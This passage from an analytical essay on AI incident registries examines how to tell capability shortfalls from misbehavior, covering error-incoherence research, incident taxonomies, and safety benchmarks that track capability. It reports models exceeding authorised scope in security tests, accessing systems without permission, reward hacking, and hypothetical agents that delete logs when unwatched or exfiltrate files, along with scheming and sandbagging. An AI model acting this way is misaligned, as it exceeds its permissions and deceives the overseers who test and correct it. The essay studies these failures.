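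Better evidence of misbehavior comes from replays in which investigators made the surroundings look more realistic just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. With this change, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If it had been going ahead because it mistakenly believed the target was fake, it should have done so less often once it thought the target might be real.

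When investigators inserted a flat statement that the system was real, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. That drop could mean that the model gives too little weight to instructions still in its context, or that it has trouble keeping track of them. On balance, the results suggest misbehavior with some incapacity.

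The internal research model is closer to the middle. It ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, misread the results, and later stopped on its own after recognizing a real company. That may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. But when investigators gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. Part of the fault therefore lay in the original test, which gave it no such option. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in the fourth incident, tried to quit when its task became impossible, but the command did not work.

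Opus 4.7 most resembles the assistant who buys apples. It recognized that the company was real and assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%. The model seems to have acted as it did because it mistakenly believed it had permission.

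However, Opus 4.7 almost never checked that belief, raising the question of authorization in only 1.5% of replays. Under the Codex test, it was misaligned, because a simple question was enough to show that it could tell it lacked permission. The similar definition in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* requires that a system knew it was violating the user's intent, and there is little sign that Opus 4.7 knew this. Christiano's definition does not settle the case, since an aligned assistant can misjudge when to ask. Whether a system could tell is easier to test than whether it knew, but the Codex test will count some careless mistakes as misbehavior.

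Anthropic is cautious about its methods because models don't always put their reasoning into words, their answers changed with the phrasing of the questions, and the tools for examining their internal states gave only weak evidence. The company was also investigating its own products.

A separate incident is harder to attribute to a false assurance about internet access because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 that access for a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

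## Whether random and systematic errors mark the difference

In most runs of the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 stayed within the intended scope. That suggests investigators could sort failures by repeating a task many times and seeing how consistently the model fails, which would be simpler than studying what the model could tell about its user's wishes. A model might be pursuing a goal of its own if it fails the same way every time, or just be confused if its failures vary.

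In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of this consistency, in research that began in a fellowship program at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal. Although they did not design the measure for sorting incidents, they link consistent errors to misalignment and inconsistent ones to accidents, and registries could use that link if it were dependable.

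### Bias and variance

The measure divides a model's error on a question into two parts. Bias reflects how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance reflects how much its answers differ between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to many versions of a model, each with its own training run. Hägele and colleagues apply it to a single model that attempts the same question many times. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

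error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a set of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. Each answer becomes four numbers, with 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. It is 0 for A and 2 for any other option.

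A model that always picks B has an error of 2. Its answers never vary, so the error is all bias and its incoherence is 0.

A model that picks each of the four options equally often is wrong three times in four, so its average error is 1.5. Its average answer is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so its bias² is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, so the model's incoherence is 0.5.

| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
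|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among the four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks A 90% of the time and B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row only ever makes one mistake, but its incoherence is 0.9 because it makes that mistake rarely. If a task has two possible outcomes and a model fails with probability *q*, the model's error is 2*q*, its bias² is 2*q*² and its variance is 2*q*(1 − *q*). Its incoherence is therefore 1 − *q*, which is its success rate. On such a task, a rare failure always counts as mostly variance, whatever caused it.

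For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues' main results use a different measure of error, but they found the same general pattern with squared error.

### What the experiments found

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 samples per question. All of these models are now well out of date. The tasks were:

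- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge;
- real programming problems, with automatic tests to check which parts of an agent's code worked;
- questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how the model would respond to disconnection;
- an artificial task, for which they trained small models of their own to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

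The clearest result is that models' errors were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, on all of these tasks.

Some critics called this result obvious, since longer tasks are harder and models make more mistakes on them. But a higher failure rate does not by itself raise incoherence. On a single question, a higher failure rate lowers incoherence if the mix of mistakes stays the same, as the table suggests. To check whether difficulty explained the result, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

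Another critic pointed out that this check doesn't settle the matter, because a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain could justify nearly any of them. The correlation between length and incoherence would then come from the questions rather than the models. An attempt might also run long because the model was already going back and forth between answers. The correlation holds even if both objections are right, but the experiments don't establish that longer reasoning makes a model more erratic. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

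As the Qwen3 models got larger, incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Part of the fall on easy questions could be an artifact, because Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer key is always right. When the key is wrong, a good model will keep giving the true answer, which the measure counts as a consistent error. In the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger, so the remaining errors were more incoherent.

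Other researchers have found that errors become more consistent as models get larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two families of models on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 additional samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

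Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and changed nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of math problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

This does not contradict the result about length. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, not longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. Althoubi also looked only at wrong answers, whereas error-incoherence also rises when a model switches between right and wrong answers. Still, it would be too simple to conclude that thinking more makes a model's mistakes more random.

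### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs coherently pursuing a goal that nobody trained them for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but starts reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They still worry about bad goals that developers train into a system by mistake, so they think reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, deserves relatively more attention.

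RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled or self-undermining. The technical measure is only the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias, so a nearly perfect model can be highly incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high incoherence should reassure anyone that it would not pursue goals against human interests.

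Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would be much less worrying, because any goal it pursued outside its training would vary between copies of the model and over time. The experiments compare separate attempts, so they don't quite support his claim. An earlier reply for the authors, under RobertM's post, conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that they had not studied whether errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. The revised paper calls its measure "error-incoherence", though it still often uses "incoherence" alone.

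The difference matters because a single attempt can do serious harm. Suppose an agent tries to copy a company's private files in one run out of 100, and in that run it works methodically for hours until it succeeds. If the outcome measured is whether the files leave the company, the agent's incoherence is 0.99, even though it pursued its goal coherently throughout the run that did the harm.

An agent's steps can also vary because it is pursuing a goal competently. Rabanser and colleagues measure separately whether an agent reaches the same outcome each time and whether it takes similar steps to get there. An agent that finds a new route whenever someone blocks the old one would reach the same outcome very consistently, even though its steps varied.

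RobertM also argued that the paper's abstract emphasized the experiments in which larger models were more incoherent, even though coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein disputed that count, which depends on how much weight each experiment gets, but agreed that the relationship between size and coherence is complex. Sohl-Dickstein also apologized for sloppy parts of the paper's blog post, which the authors had by then revised. The post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

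RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein did not resolve their disagreement about deception. RobertM thought the paper basically assumed away deceptive schemers, meaning systems that behave well until they have a chance to act on other goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted, which the framework counts as bias. That would be true once the schemer acted, but it would show no bias from scheming during a test in which it chose to behave well. A low-bias result is therefore weak evidence against scheming unless the test gives the model a real opportunity to scheme.

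One defender of the paper made a better case for its relevance, arguing that a system with strong general abilities and the wrong goal should usually know what serves that goal and do it, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are then some evidence that a system isn't of this kind. This seems right, but even the defender thought the evidence extremely weak for much more capable systems. The models in the artificial task had at most about 5 million parameters, while the largest Qwen3 model in the experiments had 32 billion.

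### Sorting registry entries

RobertM's most useful point for registries is that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. In the artificial task, the smaller models stalled before reaching the lowest point because they could no longer follow the right path. They had no propensity to stop there, but the measure counts the shortfall as bias. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing and asked whether RobertM meant "intention". RobertM's distinction is close to the one between a capability shortfall and misbehavior, and the formula has no term for it.

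Self-consistent errors show the same problem in more familiar models. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle may give that date every time. Its error would be entirely bias, even though the model has no hidden goal. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in training data may cause some of these errors, though they did not test this.

Misbehavior can also be either random or systematic. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code while showing awareness that users did not want this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a reward-hacking rate of 80% with one prompt and 95% with another that asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

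If every attempt ends in either cheating or an honest success, those rates give an incoherence of 0.2 and 0.05. Kimi K2 Thinking, which worked around the errors in its coding task in 13% of runs, would have an incoherence of 0.87. All three figures describe cheating, but MIRI's examples would count mostly as bias by this measure, and Kimi's mostly as variance.

Each combination of cause and consistency is therefore possible:

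| | The same failure every time | A failure in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not** | A model has learned a false date and always gives it. | A model does not know the date and guesses. |
| **Could, and did not** | A model cheats on a test whenever it gets the chance. | A model usually does the work but sometimes cheats. |

The result also depends on which runs an investigator includes. Suppose an agent believes nobody is watching in 10% of runs, and deletes its activity logs in exactly those runs. Its incoherence is 0.9 over all the runs, but 0 if the investigator repeats only the runs in which it believes nobody is watching, although the agent has not changed. Variation can even be deliberate, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably.

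Some variation in an agent's performance has little to do with incapacity or misbehavior. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three possible sources: randomness in the model's output and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's planning between runs. If an instruction has two reasonable meanings, an agent may follow one today and the other tomorrow. Half of its attempts might count as failures, though a clearer instruction could prevent them.

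Another response to the "hot mess" research divides incoherent failures into at least three kinds, each with its own test:

- The agent loses track of something it read earlier. Repeating the information just before the decision should prevent the failure.
- The agent never looks for information it needs. Giving it an explicit way to ask should help.
- The agent has the information and still acts badly. Failures of this kind should persist through both changes.

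These tests would be more useful to an investigator than the share of error due to variance, because each gives some evidence of the cause. Anthropic did something similar when it replayed its security incidents. The effect of a scope reminder on Mythos 5 faded within a few turns, which fits losing track. Opus 4.7 rarely questioned whether it had permission, which looks more like a failure to seek information.

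Most registries could not calculate error-incoherence anyway, because an entry usually describes one event, and nobody can estimate variance from a single event. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but passed only 12 every time. Someone who saw a single success or failure could not tell whether the agent would get the same result consistently.

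Editors working from news reports also lack the records they would need to repeat the event. Outside investigators sometimes get more access. For example, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts of its security tests and access to employees, initially for eight weeks, so that METR could investigate independently. A registry could not expect such access for every entry.

When a developer can rerun an event, the failure rate is still worth recording, labeled as a failure rate. It helps estimate how many times the failure will recur across all of a model's users, which a recurrence test like the one for medical devices would require. It also affects the choice of remedy. Taking the majority of five answers would reduce the error rate of the model in the last row of the first table from 10% to less than 1%, but it would not help a model that always picks B.

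Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers from o4-mini reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, without affecting bias. They note that this is often impractical for agents, because an agent's actions can be irreversible. Five copies of a coding agent could vote on whether to delete a database, but only if the system collected their votes before any copy ran the command.

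## How mixing the two changes incident counts and research priorities

Researchers sort the entries in a registry into categories so they can identify trends. If one category contains both capability shortfalls and misbehavior, its total can fall while one of the two becomes more common.

### The MIT taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from many published sources and sorts them into seven domains. The seventh is "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". As the AI Incident Database describes it, this domain includes:

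- 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, for example through reward hacking;
- 7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattacks;
- 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that do not work reliably or effectively under varying conditions.

Other subdomains cover opaque decision-making and AI welfare. A single figure for the domain therefore combines systems too weak for their jobs with dangerously capable ones.

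In one snapshot of 988 classified incidents, the database had 261 in this domain. Of these, 253 (97%) were in subdomain 7.3, which was also the largest subdomain overall. Only eight were in the domain's other subdomains, which include misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Someone who read that there had been 261 "AI system safety" incidents could easily think that far more of them involved misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

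The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now covers 1,600 incidents from the same database. Its largest domain is misuse by malicious actors, followed by domain 7. An earlier version placed the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 incidents in 7.3, which fits the snapshot.

The figure for 7.3 is only a rough count of capability shortfalls, because the classifier assigns each incident to one subdomain. A chatbot's invented citation might go under "false or misleading information", in the misinformation domain, which had 105 incidents in the snapshot. An agent that deletes a database against instructions has failed to work reliably, so the deletion could go under 7.3 even if the agent could tell that its user had forbidden it.

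### A falling share

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of incidents in the tracker attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. AI systems are getting better at their tasks, but the falling share is weak evidence of this because it also depends on how many other incidents are recorded. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing proportion of incidents over the same years, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

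Suppose a registry records 100 incidents in one year, 40 of them capability shortfalls, and 300 incidents four years later, 60 of them shortfalls. The share of shortfalls has halved, from 40% to 20%, but their number has risen by half.

Some shortfalls may also have moved to another category. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that the shares of incidents involving false or misleading information and fraud had risen every year since 2022, around when chatbots became popular. If chatbots' false statements replaced failures by older systems, 7.3 would shrink even if AI systems failed as often as before.

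The tracker's current summary no longer mentions the rise in false information. It also describes the share for 7.3 as falling "between 2021 and 2025", while the April version described it as falling "each year since 2021". The new wording is weaker because a share can fall over four years without falling every year.

Other figures have changed more. An older version from the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified 35% of incidents as high risk under the EU AI Act and 3% as involving prohibited uses, compared with 26% and 5% in the current version. New incidents or new labels for old ones could explain the difference. The current figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. In one summary, the prohibited share has risen every year since 2022 to reach 4% in 2025, while another gives 5% for the whole dataset. Both can be right only if the share was above 5% in 2026 or before 2022. A change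 of a few percentage points between versions may therefore not reflect a trend.

The choice of registry makes an even larger difference. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied the same taxonomy to 9,001 incidents from three databases, about two-thirds of them from the OECD's monitor of news reports. Domain 7 made up 13% of these incidents, half its share in the AI Incident Database snapshot.

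### Agreement on labels

Language models assign the tracker's labels through a process that Arcola AI built and runs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well they do this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the reports in the database, and then resolved their differences to produce a single set of labels. The team compared eight models' labels with this set, using the reviewers' initial agreement with each other as a baseline.

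The models did fairly well by that standard. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the human baseline missed it by about one incident in ten. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the baseline on all five sets of labels after the team clarified the instructions for one of them, the EU AI Act risk levels. The team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the improvement may not fully carry over to other incidents. When the models classified each incident three times, Opus 4.6 gave consistent labels 94% of the time, and the least consistent model did so 69% of the time.

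The human baseline was itself low in places. The two reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

This pilot can't show how well anyone separates misalignment from lack of capability, because only two of the ten incidents came from domain 7. If a classifier mislabeled even 3% of the snapshot's 253 capability incidents as misalignment, it would add about eight incidents, doubling the number in domain 7 outside 7.3. A reader might then mistake the labeling errors for a surge in misaligned AI.

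*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes another small check, on incidents involving injuries from autonomous vehicles and incidents involving chatbots. On the same kind of scale, a model agreed with human raters slightly more than the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.56 for vehicles, 0.81 against 0.68 for chatbots). Each comparison used at most six pairs of raters. In a larger test by Allmendinger and colleagues, their main model scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents.

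High agreement shows that labels are repeatable, but the labels can still be wrong about the cause, because a person and a model given the same incomplete news story will probably make the same guess.

### When a total hides the change

Suppose a registry records 80 capability shortfalls and 20 cases of misbehavior in one year. The table shows two ways the next year could go.

| | Capability shortfalls | Misbehavior | Total |
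|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Second year, if systems become more capable | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Second year, if people report many more trivial errors | 380 | 20 | 400 |

In the middle row, the total falls by a fifth, which a company or government could present as progress on safety even though misbehavior has doubled and now makes up half of all incidents. The total falls because shortfalls, which halved, made up 80% of incidents at the start. The overall change is 0.8 × (−50%) + 0.2 × 100% = −20%.

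The more uneven the starting counts, the larger the changes a total can hide. In the AI Incident Database's snapshot, subdomain 7.3 accounts for 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7. If incidents in 7.3 fell by 10%, or about 25, the other eight could quadruple to 32 and the domain total would still fall slightly, to 260.

The bottom row shows the opposite distortion. The total quadruples while misbehavior stays the same, so someone who reads a headline about the total might think AI is getting out of control. A new reporting form or a newly popular chatbot could cause this increase.

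NIST's slides *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps* present AI Incident Database data sorted by the MIT taxonomy and state that "related incidents are growing rapidly". A note adds that most harm from AI goes unreported. If most incidents go unreported, a modest increase in the share that is reported can look like rapid growth in incidents.

Setting a minimum severity would remove trivial errors and help with the bottom row, but only if people could agree on severity, and the pilot's reviewers often disagreed. A minimum would not help with the middle row if the shortfalls and the misbehavior were equally serious.

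Separate counts would still need a measure of use, like the mileage of self-driving test cars. If cases of misbehavior doubled from 20 in the first year to 40 in the second while use of AI tripled, the rate per use would fall by a third. Readers would need both the rate, to see how well the systems behave, and the count, to see how much misbehavior the world has to deal with.

Loose wording can add to the impression that AI is out of control. Researchers sometimes call a system "misaligned" when they mean only that training did not make it do what they wanted, but many readers will picture a machine with plans of its own. If the cause was a badly designed test or a gap in the system's abilities, the word also draws attention away from the people who built and released it.

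### Fixes that work against each other

Mixed counts matter more if reducing one kind of failure makes another worse, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that this can happen. They distinguish between harms caused by incompetence, where a system is bad at something, and harms caused by misdirected competence, where the danger comes from what it does well.

Someone who worries about misinformation will want models to hallucinate less, but someone who worries that AI systems could escape human control may object because the same work can make models more competent. A misaligned model that knows more about the world and its own situation could deceive its overseers more effectively or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities.

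They describe a similar problem with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A developer might reduce it by giving a model better access to facts, so that it can contradict a mistaken user, but that could also make the model more aware of its own circumstances.

One objection is that such conflicts are rare in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work helps with both kinds of harm, such as removing dangerous or unreliable material from training data, and they think tests by outside evaluators could help too. But an evaluator still has to choose what to test, and might check a model for demographic bias when the greater danger is that it can copy itself to other computers, or the reverse. Jha and colleagues ask anyone who thinks the goals are broadly compatible to make a positive case for that view.

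Their argument is conceptual. They leave for future research the question of how much reducing hallucination adds to the capabilities a model would need for deception. They give good reason to think that the conflict can occur, but they don't show how often it does or how much it matters.

The size of the conflict probably depends on the fix. A developer can reduce hallucinations by giving a model more knowledge, which makes it more capable. The developer could instead reward the model for admitting ignorance, which doesn't necessarily add much ability. A law firm can check every citation before filing, which doesn't change the model at all. An incident total doesn't help in choosing among these fixes. Recording whether the model could tell it was guessing would help, because rewarding honesty about uncertainty works only if the model has some sense of when it is uncertain.

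### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

Researchers have found a similar mixture in safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the models that did well on these benchmarks were simply the more capable ones. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They gave each model a capability score based on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of benchmark results that varied most across models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. In the table, a higher safety score is always better.

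| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
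| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability more closely than a typical capability benchmark tracked another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the computing power used in training.

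A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers sometimes measure this with the Brier score, which adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. On a test of general knowledge, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A developer could therefore improve a model's Brier score by making the model more knowledgeable, even if it became no better at judging when it might be wrong.

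A developer could lower a mixed incident total in much the same way, by reducing capability shortfalls alone.

Ren and colleagues write that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain. They are skeptical of verbal distinctions between alignment and capability, and would rather measure the correlation each time. Their skepticism is a useful warning for registries, although a correlation across many models can't establish why one model failed in a particular case.

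A safety benchmark can be useful even when its scores correlate highly with capability. If a model gives safer medical advice because it knows more medicine, the advice is still safer. But it would be a mistake to credit the improvement to safety work, or to assume that the model also behaves more safely when nobody is checking.

These 2024 results are now a historical baseline, since the models tested included Llama 3 and Mixtral. Later studies found that some safety benchmarks still correlate with capability, while others correlate weakly or negatively. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe behavior in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

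Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that whether a benchmark seems to measure safety or capability can depend on how researchers score it. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models from 2024 and 2025, a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly accepted correlated at only 0.16. On R-Judge's headline score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 models.

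Wang and colleagues also tested models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in these scenarios (correlation of −0.44) but did better at ordinary customer service tasks (0.60). If these tendencies carried over to real use, more capable systems would bring fewer shortfalls and more misbehavior, as in the middle row of the incident example.

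In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests their designers had labeled as measuring ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behavior often correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same thing. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. Desai and colleagues give the example of accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. It tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ's questions have a correct answer that follows from a short passage, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

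### The case for keeping failures in the safety record

So far, the evidence supports recording capability shortfalls separately from misbehavior. The best argument against removing shortfalls from safety records comes from people who think society already pays too little attention to them.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics of AI, like its promoters, tend to assume that it works, so debates about ethics or superhuman machines skip the question of whether a product does what its seller claims. The paper cites a Michigan algorithm that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man it accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

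To show that this was part of a pattern, Raji and colleagues went through more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository. They kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of a technology sold as AI or as data-driven had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks, such as predicting from someone's face whether they are a criminal.
- Engineering failures, including design mistakes and missing safety features.
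- Failures after release, when a system meets conditions, attacks or interactions that its developers did not prepare for.
- Communication failures, when a seller exaggerates or misrepresents what a product can do.

A better model would solve only some of these problems. No amount of progress will allow software to read criminality from a face, and the remedy for false advertising is to stop the advertiser. If a registry moved all of these cases to a list of capability shortfalls, people might assume that the next generation of models would fix them.

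Raji and colleagues also point out that failures of this kind are relatively easy to act on. If a product doesn't work, regulators have a simple reason to take it off the market and don't have to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as they would with a working product. They can often show that it doesn't work by measuring its performance. Leaving these cases out of a safety record would remove some of the clearest grounds for action.

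The usual reply is that companies want their products to work because customers will otherwise leave, so charities and public funders should spend their limited money on dangers that companies have less reason to address. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk go further and argue that making current systems more dependable speeds up their adoption, which pays for more powerful ones.

That reply is fairly convincing for a coding assistant whose users can switch to a competitor. It is much weaker for the Michigan algorithm, because the state was the customer and the people it accused could not switch. Commercial pressure is least likely to correct a failure when the person harmed did not choose the product, so these shortfalls most need a public record.

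The 2022 paper treated fears of losing control of AI as extremely premature because they presupposed systems that could carry out a clearly stated objective. That argument is weaker now because current agents often can. Failures of product functionality have also gained some official recognition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included them among the risks of general-purpose AI and reproduced much of Raji and colleagues' taxonomy.

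Their argument is still a strong reason to keep harmful shortfalls in safety records. It is much weaker for harmless ones, because all 283 of their cases involved reported harm. A registry could leave out failed benchmarks and unused wrong answers without losing any of those cases.

### Whether registries steer budgets

Both sides assume that what a registry counts affects what people work on. Evidence for this is thin. Ren and colleagues state that benchmarks influence how the field allocates effort and funding, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that the *2026 World Disasters Report* and Time magazine have used the tracker's results, so the figures do reach an audience. However, none of the work discussed here traces a funding decision to a change in incident counts.

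The closest evidence comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in US Securities and Exchange Commission filings. Only 23 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its description of the risk to mention the particular technology, product or harm. Companies added a new type of AI risk to their filings 972 times, and just 6% of these additions came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added AI risks at about the same time.

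These filings are for investors, so a company could change its research priorities without changing them, but they do bear on the claim of neglect. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call system failures, a group that combines 7.3 with false information and security weaknesses. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, the figure was 2%. Companies seem willing to acknowledge that their systems can fail. But for 245 of 383 disclosed incidents in domain 7, the company named only itself as the harmed party in the relevant passages. That supports Raji and colleagues' concern about who gets overlooked.

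Publicity can change behavior. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' accuracy after an outside audit made those gaps public. In both cases, the public could see how particular companies had performed. An industry-wide count of AI incidents puts much less pressure on any one company.

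They also cite a comparison of recorded incidents with the documents developers publish about their models. It found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. Yet fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for the vast majority of incidents in the tracker's largest domain. In this case, at least, a high incident count does not seem to have drawn much attention.

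The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with a newer model and revised instructions, which may soon allow a better test of whether the categories themselves affect where money goes. Some totals will probably change even though the underlying events have not. If funders or AI companies then shifted their priorities to match, that would be good evidence of an effect.

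## Whether more capable systems are safer

If incident counts fall as AI models improve, it is tempting to conclude that more capable systems are safer. The argument has four steps:

1. Many recorded failures are capability shortfalls.
2. More capable systems have fewer shortfalls.
3. Gains in capability therefore reduce recorded failures.
4. Gains in capability therefore reduce risk.

Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusions also depend on assumptions about how people use better systems and about the goals of those systems. The conclusion about risk is wrong for some of the most serious harms.

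### Fewer shortfalls, harder tasks

About a quarter of the classified incidents in the AI Incident Database snapshot were in the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. That share is large enough to say that many incidents are capability shortfalls, although the subdomain probably also includes some misbehavior.

The best recent evidence that shortfalls are shrinking comes from METR's work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a longer time horizon fails less often at tasks of any given length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27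 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Models still fail in recognizable ways. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it also focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

Recorded failures may not fall as models improve, because people give better models harder work. Suppose users only chose tasks as long as the current model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Half of those tasks would fail every year, however fast the models improved. Real users also give models many easy tasks, so the actual failure rate is below half, but it need not keep falling.

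The total also includes incidents that capability gains may make more common. Misuse by malicious actors is now the largest domain in the MIT tracker, and better voice cloning helps scammers. A registry could therefore record more incidents each year even if models became steadily less likely to fail at any particular task.

### A larger loss from a lower failure rate

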